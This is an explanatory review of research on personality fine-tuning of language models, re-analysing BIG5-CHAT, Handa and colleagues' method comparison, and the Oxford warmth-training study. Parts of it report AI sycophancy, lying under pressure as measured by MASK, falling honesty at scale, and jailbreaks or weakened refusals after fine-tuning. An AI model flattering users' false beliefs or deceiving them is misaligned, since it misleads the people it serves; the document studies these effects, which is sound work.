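# How fine-tuning a language model's personality affects its reasoning, honesty and safety

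## What trait fine-tuning is and how its side effects are measured

Trait fine-tuning is further training of a language model on examples that express a chosen personality trait, such as high conscientiousness or warmth. Developers use it to give an assistant a consistent manner, such as friendliness in a companionship app. The training changes the model's weights, the numbers used to compute all of its output, so it may affect more than tone. A friendlier model may also make more factual errors or agree more readily with a user who is wrong.

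Researchers look for these side effects by comparing the fine-tuned model with the original. Most results come from open models with 3 to 70 billion weights and from OpenAI's GPT-4o, all of which are much less capable than the strongest models now in use.

### The traits

Many of the studies take their traits from the Big Five, a description of human personality along five scales. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) traces the scales to factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which characteristics tend to vary together. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BIG5-CHAT*, describe each trait along with the way it tends to show in people's writing:

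- Openness is curiosity and a willingness to explore new ideas. It shows in intellectual and cultural vocabulary.
- Conscientiousness is discipline, organization and reliability. It shows in words about achievement and in a lack of swearing.
- Extraversion is sociability, assertiveness and energy. It shows in words about friends and good feelings.
- Agreeableness is compassion and cooperativeness. It shows in affectionate words and few negative ones.
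- Neuroticism is emotional instability and anxiety. It shows in words of worry, sadness and anger.

Warmth overlaps with agreeableness but is not one of the Big Five traits. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) defines it as the degree to which a model's output leads users to infer good intentions.

In one prompt from the BIG5-CHAT training data, a man tells a friend he is glad to have helped her out of a tough spot and asks how she feels now. In the high-conscientiousness reply, she thanks him and proposes that they review what happened so they can avoid it next time. In the low-conscientiousness reply, she would rather forget it and suggests a drink. The replies differ in what she proposes to do as well as in tone, so training data for a trait includes differences in content as well as style.

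### The training methods

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example responses. Training adjusts the weights so that each successive token (a word or piece of a word) of the example becomes more probable. The quantity it minimizes is

L_SFT = −Σₖ log π(yₖ | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁)

where x is the prompt, yₖ is the k-th token of the example and π is the probability the model gives it. To produce a conscientious model, researchers supply only the conscientious replies.

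Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs pairs, a preferred response and a rejected one. Li and colleagues used the same trait at its opposite level as the rejected response, so the reply about reviewing what happened would be preferred and the reply about the drink rejected. Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026), in *FATE-5*, write the quantity to minimize, here for a single pair, as

L_DPO = −log σ(β[Δ(preferred) − Δ(rejected)])

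Δ(y) = log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)

π_ref is a fixed reference copy of the model, so Δ measures how much more likely a response has become since training began. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that controls how far the model may drift from the reference. The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' Δ values, so it can fall while both responses become less likely, if the rejected one falls faster.

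Researchers usually apply either method through low-rank adapters (LoRA), which leave the original weights unchanged and train a small addition to them. A weight matrix W becomes W + (α/r)BA, where B and A are thin matrices, r is their shared inner dimension and α is a scaling constant. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, r = 8 means training about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Ibrahim and colleagues used r = 8 for their four open models, while OpenAI's service retrained all of GPT-4o's weights. Training an adapter takes fewer computing resources, but it can still change more than the model's style.

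### Reasoning, accuracy, sycophancy and deception

Studies of personality training often conflate four outcomes that can change independently. Reasoning is the ability to work out an answer, as in arithmetic. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines two of the others, accuracy and honesty. In its terms, a model's belief is the answer it gives consistently when nobody is pressing it to say anything in particular. A model is inaccurate when its belief is false. It lies when its statement differs from its belief and it intends the listener to accept the statement. A model's accuracy therefore doesn't determine whether it is honest.

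Ren and colleagues found that, across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60).

Sycophancy is agreeing with a false belief the user has stated, or dropping a correct answer when the user challenges it. Some sycophantic answers may be lies in the sense above. In others, the model may have taken the user's word as evidence, and the usual test cannot distinguish these cases.

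| Test | What the model has to do | What the score reflects |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions across many subjects | Knowledge and reasoning together |
| GSM8K | Solve arithmetic word problems | Mathematical reasoning |
| TruthfulQA | Answer questions that invite a popular misconception | Factual accuracy on misconceptions |
| Questions with a false user belief added | Answer the same question with and without the user's wrong guess | Sycophancy |
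| AdvBench | Respond to plainly harmful requests | Refusal |
| MASK | State a fact under pressure to misstate it, and again without pressure | Deliberate deception |

Ibrahim and colleagues measure sycophancy by asking a model each question twice, once plainly and once with a wrong guess attached, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The increase in the error rate when the guess is added is the effect of the user's stated belief. Questions that the model gets wrong both times don't add to this increase, so ignorance isn't counted as sycophancy. If the increase is larger in the trained model than in the original, training has made the model more sycophantic.

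TruthfulQA results need more careful interpretation than those of the other tests, because several studies use it to measure "hallucination" and its name suggests honesty. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced 817 questions that some people answer falsely, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot (GPT-3 wrongly gave arthritis as a risk). A false answer shows that the model repeated a misconception, but not that it had learned the correct answer, so Ren and colleagues class the test as one that does not measure lying.

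Studies also score answers differently, so results reported under the same name are not directly comparable. Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, so a model that replied "No comment" to every question would get a perfect score. They also offer a multiple-choice version, where the score is the share of probability the model gives to the true answers. Li and colleagues used a multiple-choice score. Ibrahim and colleagues had models write out their answers and excluded refusals from the count.

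Answer style can also affect the score. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, audited a revised version of TruthfulQA with two options per question. A simple classifier using six surface features of the answers, such as negation, hedging and length, picked the correct ones 68.9% of the time without seeing the questions, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the signal came from negation, which makes sense because the right response to a misconception is often a denial. Personality training might therefore change a model's score by making it favor denials or hedges more or less, without changing its factual knowledge, but Namjoo and colleagues did not test personality-trained models. *BenchMarker* (2026) also found 47% of a sample of the questions online. Prior exposure to them would probably inflate the scores of the original and trained models alike.

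### Two ways to subtract

Suppose a researcher trains one copy of a model high on a trait and another copy low on it, then gives both copies and the original the same test. Two different subtractions are possible:

trait contrast = score(high) − score(low)

training effect = score(trained) − score(original)

Each copy has its own training effect. The trait contrast is the high copy's effect minus the low copy's, so anything that training did equally to both copies cancels out.

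Suppose the original model scores 60 on a reasoning test, and the high-conscientiousness and low-conscientiousness copies both score 72. Each training effect is +12, and the trait contrast is zero. Someone who tested only the high copy would wrongly attribute the 12-point gain to conscientiousness, because the low copy gained just as much. Real results can look like this. In BIG5-CHAT, the original model scored 27 on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, while all ten of its SFT copies, high and low, scored between 66 and 79.

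Each copy needs to be compared with the original as well as with the other copy, because the trait contrast alone can also mislead. If the original scores 60, the high-conscientiousness copy 58 and the low-conscientiousness copy 45, the trait contrast is 13 points. But the high copy scores 2 points below the original, so the contrast comes from the low copy's 15-point drop rather than any gain from training for high conscientiousness.

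Either can also be noise. GPQA, a hard science test, has 448 questions in the version Li and colleagues used, so each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points. If we treat two such scores as independent, their difference has a standard error of about 3.1 points, so a 3-point difference is weak evidence that the models really differ. Comparing the models question by question is more sensitive. Ibrahim and colleagues did this with McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

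### Rival causes of a changed score

When a score changes after trait fine-tuning, the cause could be the trait itself, fine-tuning in general, the answer format, the length of responses, or a trait prompt left in place during testing.

Fine-tuning can erode a model's skills or safeguards regardless of what the training text expresses. The control for this is a second model trained on the same conversations in a different style. Ibrahim and colleagues used a "cold" version of their data, which was direct and emotionally neutral. They trained the warm and cold versions of the open models with identical settings, but GPT-4o needed a lower learning rate for the cold version, so its two versions are less closely matched. In Big Five experiments, the copy trained on the opposite trait partly serves as a control. A third copy trained on neutral replies would be a better one, since it would also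 help show which end of the trait changed the score.

Answer format can change a score more than personality plausibly could. A model that can pick the right option may still fail to give it in the form the scoring software accepts. Fine-tuning can cause or fix this problem. Researchers can check for it by counting the answers the software could not read, scoring the same questions a second way, or training a control model on neutral examples in the same format.

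Length is harder to deal with. A short reply leaves less room for reasoning steps or qualifications, and in the Ibrahim study the warm models' replies averaged 734 characters, against 877 for the original models. Comparing the two ends of a trait does not remove the problem, because length can differ between them too. In the BIG5-CHAT data, high-extraversion replies average 57 tokens and low-extraversion replies 51. The standard control is to include length as a variable in the statistical analysis. But if the trait makes replies shorter and shorter replies are less accurate, this adjustment removes part of the trait's real effect.

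The last alternative explanation for a change in scores is the prompt. Li and colleagues trained their models with an instruction naming the trait and its level, and they gave the same kind of instruction during testing. Their scores therefore combine the effect of training on the weights with the effect of the instruction during the test. To separate the two, a researcher needs four sets of scores, from the original and the trained model, each tested with and without the instruction. The difference between the two models without the instruction is due to the training.

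### How strongly did the trait take?

If a trait causes a side effect, strengthening the trait should usually increase the effect. Checking this requires a measure of trait strength. The most common measure, a human personality questionnaire on which the model rates its agreement with statements from 1 to 5, is unstable.

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, gave personality questionnaires to 25 open models, with the questions in 250 orders and 100 paraphrased forms. Reordering alone could shift the trait scores substantially. Larger models were steadier, but even those above 400 billion parameters showed standard deviations of more than 0.3 on the five-point scale. Step-by-step reasoning before each answer generally made the answers more variable, including in two Claude models from 2025. Rewriting the items to suit a language model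 did not make the answers more stable.

An instability of that size does not hide whether training worked. In BIG5-CHAT, the high and low SFT copies of the larger model averaged about 5.0 and 1.3 on one questionnaire, a gap too large for the instability to explain. But it does undermine finer comparisons, such as a claim that one method induced a trait 0.2 points more strongly than another. A questionnaire also cannot rank models that all score at the top of its scale. Instead of using questionnaires, Ibrahim and colleagues scored the warmth of the models' actual replies, which is a better guide to what users will encounter, and checked with human raters that people also found them warmer.

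### What different kinds of evidence can show

Comparing two copies of the same model, one trained to be high in a trait and the other low, cancels the effects of training that they share and can show whether the direction of the trait matters. Comparing a warmth-trained model with a cold-trained control can show whether warmth in particular reduces accuracy, at least in the models tested. Refusal and jailbreak tests measure safety more directly, where a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a harmful request it was trained to refuse. Other kinds of fine-tuning can weaken refusals too, so the choice of control is very important in these tests.

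Prompts and activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal activations while it runs, can produce a trait without retraining the model. If a side effect also appears under these methods, fine-tuning cannot fully explain it. Measurements of a model's activations can suggest why a trait and a side effect occur together, but a correlation between them needs to be confirmed by an intervention. Developers' accounts of their own products cover conditions that no laboratory test reproduces. However, a product update may change several things at once, and outsiders can seldom rerun it with one of them held fixed.

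## Models trained high or low on a Big Five trait, tested on reasoning and truthfulness

In BIG5-CHAT, Li and colleagues trained models high and low on each of the five traits and gave them all the same tests. For every trait, the results therefore show both how the high and low models differ and what effect the training had. They concluded that high conscientiousness, high agreeableness, low extraversion and low neuroticism improve reasoning, which broadly matches what psychologists find in people.

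The paper's tables support only part of that claim. In all four combinations of model size and training method, high conscientiousness scored higher on average than low conscientiousness, and low extraversion scored higher than high extraversion. The results for agreeableness and neuroticism reverse depending on the training method or model size. Most of the apparent gain over the original 70B model comes from one test, which the original probably failed because of the answer format.

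The models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, open models with 8 and 70 billion weights that Meta released in 2024. Li and colleagues published the final version of the study at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in July 2025.

### Where the training dialogues came from

Language models wrote the training data, which consists of 100,000 short exchanges, each with a remark from one speaker and a reply from another. The human-written input was 846,304 Facebook posts by people who had taken a Big Five questionnaire. For each trait, Li and colleagues trained a copy of the 8B model on the posts of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring thirds. This copy, which they call an expert generator, learned to complete a post from its first five words, given a trait and a level.

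Facebook posts make poor dialogue, so the expert generators did not write the replies alone. At each step a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token it could produce next. Li and colleagues added half of the expert's score to the score from the 70B model:

z_combined = z_base + 0.5 z_expert

They then took the token with the highest total. The large model keeps the reply coherent, and the expert shifts the word choice toward the trait. They used this method on 10,000 social scenarios and produced ten replies to each, one high and one low for each of the five traits.

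The BIG5-CHAT replies express the traits. Two graduate students compared 200 of them with replies that the 70B model wrote from a trait prompt alone. They judged the BIG5-CHAT reply more expressive of the trait in 50.3% of cases, less expressive in 10.0%, and equally expressive in the rest.

The training data is all small talk about favors, outings and mishaps, with no arithmetic problems or exam questions, so any change in a reasoning score is a side effect of the personality training.

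### Average scores of the 70B model

Li and colleagues averaged nine scores. Two were for mathematics (GSM8K and MathQA), two for everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA and PIQA), and one each for social situations (SocialIQA), misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and general knowledge (MMLU). The other two came from running GPQA, the hard science test, once without worked examples and once with five. The original model averaged 53.0.

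| Trait | SFT, high | SFT, low | DPO, high | DPO, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 59.1 | 57.7 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| Conscientiousness | 59.6 | 56.2 | 50.8 | 41.9 |
| Extraversion | 58.7 | 59.8 | 47.0 | 58.7 |
| Agreeableness | 59.2 | 56.2 | 47.3 | 50.7 |
| Neuroticism | 57.8 | 60.0 | 35.8 | 55.5 |

The pattern that Li and colleagues report appears in the SFT columns. Every SFT copy also scores higher than the original, by 3.2 to 7.0 points. Li and colleagues concluded that training on the dialogues does not impair question answering and can improve reasoning.

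The paper treats the smaller gaps unevenly. It says openness has no clear effect and counts low extraversion as a benefit, but under SFT the openness gap (1.4 points) is larger than the extraversion gap (1.1 points). The case for low extraversion depends on the DPO results, where the gap is 11.7 points.

### The CommonsenseQA score

The original 70B model scored 27.0 on CommonsenseQA, where guessing among the five options would score 20. The same model scored 80.4 on PIQA, the other test of everyday knowledge, and the original 8B model scored 51.8 on CommonsenseQA. The larger model is unlikely to know less about everyday life than the smaller one.

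A format failure better explains the untrained 70B model's score. The score rose to 60.0 when Li and colleagues added one sentence before the questions telling the model it was a person with high openness, and to 59.9 when the sentence described low openness instead. One sentence can't teach a model everyday facts, but it can change how the model begins its answer.

The SFT copies' large gains on this test go straight into the averages. Removing it and averaging the other eight scores gives a different picture for conscientiousness:

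| | All nine scores | Without CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.98 | 56.23 |
| High-conscientiousness SFT | 59.60 | 57.35 |
| Low-conscientiousness SFT | 56.17 | 54.94 |
| Training effect, high copy | +6.62 | +1.12 |
| Training effect, low copy | +3.19 | −1.29 |
| Trait contrast | 3.43 | 2.41 |

The high copy's gain over the original falls from 6.6 points to 1.1. The difference between the high and low copies falls less, from 3.4 points to 2.4, because both had recovered from the format failure and most of that recovery cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. The low copy now scores below the original, which accounts for about half of the remaining difference.

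The other traits show the same pattern. Without the faulty CommonsenseQA test, six of the ten SFT copies score slightly above the original and four slightly below, with differences from −2.2 (low agreeableness) to +1.4 (low neuroticism). The remaining tests therefore don't support the claim that SFT on personality dialogues improves reasoning in general.

One gain does look real. On MathQA, all ten SFT copies beat the original by 3.6 to 4.3 points. The gain has nothing to do with which trait the model learned, and no high copy differs from its low partner by more than 0.7 points. A researcher who had trained only a conscientious copy could easily have mistaken this for an effect of conscientiousness.

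### Which tests produce the contrasts

For agreeableness, neuroticism and openness, much of the average difference between the high and low models comes from one test, GSM8K. Under SFT, the high-agreeableness model scored 87.0 on GSM8K and the low-agreeableness model scored 74.5. This 12.5-point gap accounts for nearly half of the average agreeableness difference, which falls from 3.0 points to 1.8 without GSM8K. Li and colleagues nonetheless describe agreeableness as having minimal impact on mathematics. GSM8K also accounts for more than half of the neuroticism difference and about three quarters of the openness difference.

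GSM8K differs from the other eight scores because the model has to write out a solution and end with a number that matches the answer key exactly. A copy trained on curt, hostile replies may skip the working, or answer in character and never give a number. Either would lower the score without any loss of arithmetic ability. Reading a sample of the low-agreeableness copy's wrong answers would show whether either happened.

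The difference between high and low conscientiousness shows up on more tests. The copy trained high on the trait leads by 4 points or more on TruthfulQA, SocialIQA, CommonsenseQA, GSM8K and MMLU, and the two copies are about level on the remaining four scores. The 4.5-point gap on MMLU is the most reliable, because that test has thousands of questions and a standard error of only 0.4.

Sampling error can't explain the conscientiousness result. The 1.3-point uncertainty that Li and colleagues report for each average is the mean of the nine individual errors, not the error of the average itself. If the errors are independent, each average has a standard error of about 0.5 points, and the difference between two averages has one of about 0.7. The 3.4-point conscientiousness difference is then five times its standard error, while the 1.1-point extraversion difference is less than twice its own.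 This calculation accounts only for the choice of test questions. Retraining the same copy with a different random seed could also change its scores, and Li and colleagues report only one result for each trait and level.

### TruthfulQA and MMLU

The original 70B model scored 58.6 on TruthfulQA. All ten SFT copies scored lower, from 50.8 (low conscientiousness) to 56.7 (low extraversion and low neuroticism). On MMLU the original scored 74.5, and all ten copies scored lower, from 68.6 (also low conscientiousness) to 73.8. The best copies are within sampling error of the original, but the worst are far outside it.

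These losses come from training in general, but their size differs between high and low levels of a trait. Training for high conscientiousness lowered the TruthfulQA score by 3.0 points, and training for low conscientiousness lowered it by 7.8. Li and colleagues write that conscientiousness consistently improves "hallucination detection", their label for TruthfulQA. That is true when high is compared with low, but training this model to be conscientious by SFT made it slightly less accurate than it was before.

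Part of the shared loss may come from quantization rather than from the dialogues. Li and colleagues quantized the weights during training, meaning they compressed them to save memory, and this can reduce accuracy. If they tested the original model uncompressed, that difference alone could explain some of the drop. Training a copy on neutral dialogues under the same settings would show whether it does.

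DPO moved TruthfulQA scores much further in both directions. The score rose to 64.6 for the model trained high on conscientiousness and fell to 38.5 for the one trained low. The higher score probably doesn't reflect a gain in knowledge, because the same model fell from 74.5 to 50.3 on MMLU, a general knowledge test. The correct answer on TruthfulQA is often a denial, and training that prefers careful replies to careless ones may simply have made denials more probable.

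### DPO and the smaller model

Under DPO, the agreeableness result reverses. The high copy of the 70B model averages 47.3 and the low copy 50.7. This weakens the claim that agreeableness aids reasoning, but it isn't good evidence that agreeableness harms it. The reversal comes from two multiple-choice tests. On MMLU, where guessing would score 25, the high copy scored 34.3 and the low copy 62.5. On CommonsenseQA they scored 21.3 and 39.2. Across the other seven scores, the high copy averages 52.9 and the low copy 50.6. The high copy scored 87.3 on GSM8K, so it could still reason, and its near-chance results on MMLU and CommonsenseQA probably reflect another formatting failure.

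DPO may be prone to this because it can make both the preferred and the rejected reply less likely, shifting probability to text that resembles neither. SFT instead trains the model to make a specific reply more likely.

The 8B model's results make the pattern even less consistent. For each model and method, the table shows the average score at the high level of each trait minus the average at the low level. The 8B averages cover seven scores instead of nine.

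| Trait | 70B, SFT | 70B, DPO | 8B, SFT | 8B, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +1.4 | −0.9 | +3.2 | +4.9 |
| Conscientiousness | +3.4 | +8.9 | +7.2 | +14.7 |
| Extraversion | −1.1 | −11.7 | −2.5 | −9.1 |
| Agreeableness | +3.0 | −3.4 | +5.1 | +3.9 |
| Neuroticism | −2.2 | −19.7 | +4.0 | +19.0 |

Only conscientiousness and extraversion affect scores in the same direction across model sizes and training methods. With each training method Li and colleagues used, the high-neuroticism version did better than the low-neuroticism version on the 8B model but worse on the 70B model. The 8B model's SFT averages were 38.8 for high neuroticism and 34.8 for low. On TruthfulQA under DPO, the high-neuroticism version scored 19.4 points higher than the low one on the 8B model and 22.8 points lower on the 70B model. This reversal would be strange if neuroticism affected models the way anxiety is supposed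 to affect people. Li and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that neuroticism has inconsistent effects on the 8B model and that agreeableness has little effect there, but their abstract doesn't limit the four-trait result to the 70B model.

The original 8B model averaged 43.9, and all twenty of its trained copies scored lower. Some of the drops are too large for personality to plausibly explain. The original solved 64.7% of the GSM8K problems, while nine of the ten SFT copies solved about 20% or fewer, and two of them solved 0.5%.

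The coding tests, which Li and colleagues ran only on the 8B model, show most clearly that a low score can reflect the format of a model's answers rather than its ability. HumanEval asks a model to complete Python functions, and MBPP asks for short Python programs. The original model scored 60.4 on HumanEval and 54.6 on MBPP. After DPO, the low-extraversion copy scored 0.0 and 51.4, and the high-neuroticism copy scored 0.0 and 52.0. Both copies still wrote working programs for about half of MBPP, so their HumanEval answers must have been in a form the scoring software rejects.

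The 8B averages leave out SocialIQA and both coding tests. This matters most for extraversion. The low-extraversion DPO copy has the highest average of any trained 8B copy, but that average excludes its zero on HumanEval. Including all ten scores shrinks its lead over the high-extraversion copy from 9.1 points to 1.7.

Conscientiousness is therefore the only trait with a consistent difference between the high and low models that doesn't depend on a single test. But the model trained to be highly conscientious beats the original in only one of the four settings, 70B with SFT, by 1.1 points with CommonsenseQA excluded. In the other three, it scores 2 to 9 points lower than the original. The results better fit the idea that training a model to be careless lowers its scores than the idea that training it to be careful raises them.

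### The instruction left in place during testing

The trained copies kept their trait instruction during testing, while the original model had none, so a training effect in these tables combines the effects of the new weights and the instruction. A trait contrast likewise reflects differences in both instructions and training.

On the 70B model, the instruction may cause most of the difference in scores between high and low conscientiousness. When Li and colleagues gave the untrained 70B model a similar instruction, high conscientiousness averaged 46.3 and low conscientiousness 41.1, a gap of 5.2 points, compared with 3.4 after SFT. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (Fitz, Romero and colleagues, 2025) also reports lower scores in models prompted to be less conscientious. The model may give wrong answers because the instruction asks it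 to play a careless person. This explanation does not fit the 8B model, which, with the instruction alone, averaged 31.5 for high conscientiousness and 34.4 for low.

The paper's wording also allows for a single adapter trained on all the traits at once, with the instruction selecting among them. The high and low versions would then share the same weights, and the instruction would account for the entire difference between them. A test without the instruction would also be closer to the case developers care about, where the personality is in the weights and users see no prompt that names it.

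### The comparison with human psychology

Li and colleagues compare their 70B results with psychological research that, by their summary, associates openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness with better reasoning, and extraversion and neuroticism with worse. They find a match on every trait except openness. This is weak evidence, because five coin tosses would match at least four of the five predictions 19% of the time.

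The human pattern also differs from the one they describe. In *Personality and Intelligence*, Anglim, Dunlop and colleagues (2022) combined studies of more than 160,000 people. Of the Big Five traits, openness had the strongest correlation with intelligence, at about 0.20, followed by neuroticism, at about −0.09, and the other three had weaker correlations. Orderliness, a component of conscientiousness, was associated with slightly lower intelligence.

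These results barely match the correlations between personality and intelligence in people. Openness has the strongest correlation in people, but Li and colleagues report no clear effect for it in models. Neuroticism has the second strongest, but its effect is positive in one of their two models and negative in the other. Conscientiousness has the most consistent effect in the models, but almost no correlation with intelligence in people.

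Some of the evidence Li and colleagues cite for conscientiousness concerns school and university performance. Conscientious students get better grades, but a likely reason is that they study more and hand work in on time. A language model answering a fixed list of questions has no equivalent of months of study. Any parallel with humans would be in how carefully the model checks its answers, and multiple-choice tests that score a model on the option it chooses leave little room for that.

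The human and model figures also measure different things. The human figures are correlations across people who differ in many ways, and even a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only 4% of the variation in intelligence. The model figures come from training one model to the extremes of a trait. The 70B copies scored near the very ends of the questionnaire scale, which makes them closer to caricatures than to ordinary people who are highly conscientious. There is no strong reason to expect the human and model figures to agree, and even if they had the same sign, that would not show that a model reasons better for the same reason a person does.

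### Adapters compared with examples and steering

In *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*, Handa, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of inducing each Big Five trait and measured the side effects of each on the same tests. They used Google's Gemma-2-2B-IT, which has about 2 billion weights, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Li and colleagues also used. The first method puts example replies for all the traits into the prompt and then asks the model to adopt one trait. The second trains a LoRA adapter on replies that express the trait, and the third is activation steering.

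Handa and colleagues trained their adapters only on replies that were high in a trait. Their experiment therefore shows the effects of training but cannot compare high and low levels of a trait, although the five adapters can serve as rough controls for one another. A more important difference from BIG5-CHAT is that they had another language model, GPT-4.1 Mini, extract the final answer from each response, so an unusual format was less likely to count as an error.

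The table shows the change in MMLU accuracy, in percentage points, against the same model without an induced trait.

| Model and method | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, examples in prompt | −7 | −7 | −6 | −7 | −8 |
| Gemma-2-2B, adapter | −9 | +1 | 0 | −13 | −15 |
| Gemma-2-2B, steering | −3 | −43 | −14 | −45 | −25 |
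| Llama-3-8B, examples in prompt | −2 | −4 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Llama-3-8B, adapter | −2 | +1 | −1 | −3 | −1 |

In Handa and colleagues' tests, adapters and examples in the prompt lowered average MMLU scores by similar amounts. Averaged over the five traits, Gemma lost 7.2 points with adapters and 7.0 with examples, and Llama lost 1.2 and 1.6. The researchers conclude that adapters induce traits most strongly but reduce task performance, while examples reduce it little. The MMLU averages don't support that difference in performance, but Gemma's losses did vary more by trait with adapters. With examples, Gemma lost about the same for every trait, which suggests that the long prompt was the cause. With adapters, it lost nothing for two traits and 9 to 15 points for the other three.

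On GAIA, a test of practical questions a general assistant might face, the results for Gemma support the paper's conclusion more strongly. Adapters lowered Gemma's score by 4 to 8 points, while examples raised it by 6 to 9. The order was reversed on Llama, where adapters changed the score by 0 to +4 points and examples changed it by −6 to 0.

The methods also didn't induce the traits equally well, which makes their side effects harder to compare. Handa and colleagues used a classifier to measure how far each method moved a model toward a trait, on a scale from 0 to 1. For agreeableness, adapters moved Gemma by 0.97 and examples by only 0.50, so the adapter's larger loss on MMLU came with about twice the change in personality. For openness, adapters moved Llama by just 0.06, because the original's replies already read as open, so we can't learn much from that model about the side effects of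 openness.

Handa and colleagues' Llama results are the most useful to compare with BIG5-CHAT because both studies started from the same 8B model. MMLU scores changed by −3 to +1 points in the Handa study, while the five high-trait SFT models in BIG5-CHAT lost 4 to 16 points. High conscientiousness produced the largest loss of the five in BIG5-CHAT but the only gain in the Handa study. Both studies trained the same traits, so the traits can't explain why the losses were so much larger in BIG5-CHAT. Differences in how the teams read the models' answers probably explain much of the gap, but the teams also used different dialogues, prompts and adapter settings, so the comparison can't isolate one cause.

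The direction of the trait effects differs between the studies too. The agreeable Gemma lost 13 points, which would be unexpected if agreeableness aided reasoning. The 15-point loss for neuroticism fits the BIG5-CHAT pattern for the 70B model but contradicts the pattern for the 8B model. High conscientiousness had almost no effect on either model Handa and colleagues tested, which is consistent with the view that it neither helps nor harms much.

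They also measured stereotyping, using questions from a test called BBQ that leave out the information needed to answer. The correct answer is that one can't tell, and the bias score rises when a model picks the stereotyped answer instead. All five Llama adapters raised the score, by 4.7 to 16.4 points. On Gemma, four of the five adapters lowered it, by 6.0 to 14.3 points, and the openness adapter raised it by 22.3. The Llama increase looks like an effect of the training itself, because it occurred across traits as different as agreeableness and neuroticism, but the Gemma results don't follow that pattern. There were no low-trait or neutral adapters to compare against, so we can't tell how much of these changes came from the traits.

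### Later work

Studies from 2026 have added new methods more than new models. In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) continued training Llama-3-8B on eleven mixtures of text, such as legal or biomedical writing, instead of training it for chosen traits. They then measured the personality of each resulting model with a questionnaire. They report that models with weaker social traits did better on complex reasoning, which they call a suppression advantage. This appears to agree with the low-extraversion result in BIG5-CHAT.

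The agreement is weak evidence because each mixture changes a model's subject matter as well as its personality, so a correlation between personality and test scores may only reflect the subject matter. With about a dozen models, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.6 to pass the usual 5% significance test, and Wang and colleagues examined five traits, pairs of traits and several subject areas, so some correlations could pass by chance. The clearest effect in their data again comes from training in general. All eleven models scored below the original on science and mathematics questions, in both MMLU and a harder version of it. Even the model trained as a health adviser scored 62.1% on health questions, down from the original's 69.8%.

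In October 2026, Cho and colleagues trained three models of 8 to 13 billion weights on about 30,000 of the BIG5-CHAT dialogues, together with Reddit comments. Human raters gave the prompted Llama-3-8B 74.4 out of 100 for naturalness. Two earlier methods that train a personality module on the same data scored 53.6 and 66.2. Cho and colleagues' own method, which adds a round of DPO to restore fluency, scored 67.8. Loss of fluency is another side effect that could lower scores on tests with written answers, whichever trait a model has learned.

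These two studies, like BIG5-CHAT and the Handa comparison, used open models from the 2024 generation. These models get many of the test questions wrong and sometimes fail to follow the answer format. Current models make far fewer errors of both kinds, so these results are a poor guide to how much the same training would change them.

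## Warmth training, tested on factual accuracy and agreement with users

The warmth experiments at the Oxford Internet Institute have better controls than the Big Five studies. Ibrahim and colleagues trained five models to give warmer replies, then tested them with no instruction to be warm, so the prompt can't explain the results. On average, the warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The researchers also trained copies of three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, and those copies mostly kept their accuracy. This comparison is the strongest evidence that warmth, rather than fine-tuning itself, caused the errors.

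The effect varies more between models than the published averages suggest. A later study also found losses of similar size in models trained on the same kind of conversations with no warmth added.

The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) first described the experiments, and *Nature* published the final version in April 2026. The main figures are almost identical in the two versions. The *Nature* version adds a cold-trained GPT-4o, and the preprint's appendix breaks the results down by model.

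### Making the models warmer

The training data came from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share. Ibrahim and colleagues sorted the conversations into six types, such as factual questions, creative writing and refusals, and sampled equally from each. They wanted the model to be warm in all types of conversation, and they included refusals so that it would keep its ability to refuse requests. The final set had 1,617 conversations with 3,667 model replies.

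GPT-4o then rewrote every reply. The researchers instructed it to write like the user's "closest and most supportive friend" while keeping all facts and core content and adding little length. They also told it to show empathy, reassure the user, validate the user's feelings, and use informal language and the word "we".

The five models were Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o, all from 2024. To track their warmth during training, Ibrahim and colleagues used an automatic measure called SocioT Warmth. It relies on GPT-2, a small and much older language model, to estimate how probable a reply would be if a friend or a stranger had said it. In simplified form:

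warmth(text) = log P(text | "My friend said") − log P(text | "The stranger said")

The full measure also uses a lover, a mentor and an idol as warm speakers, and an enemy, an examiner and a dictator as cold ones. On 1,500 prompts kept out of training, warmth rose steeply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so the researchers tested the models after two passes.

### Errors on factual questions

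Ibrahim and colleagues tested the models on 500 questions each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (misconceptions) and MedQA (medical exams), plus all 125 disinformation items from MASK (conspiracy theories and similar falsehoods). They reworded the medical questions to sound like a user asking about a relative. The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o marked each answer right or wrong.

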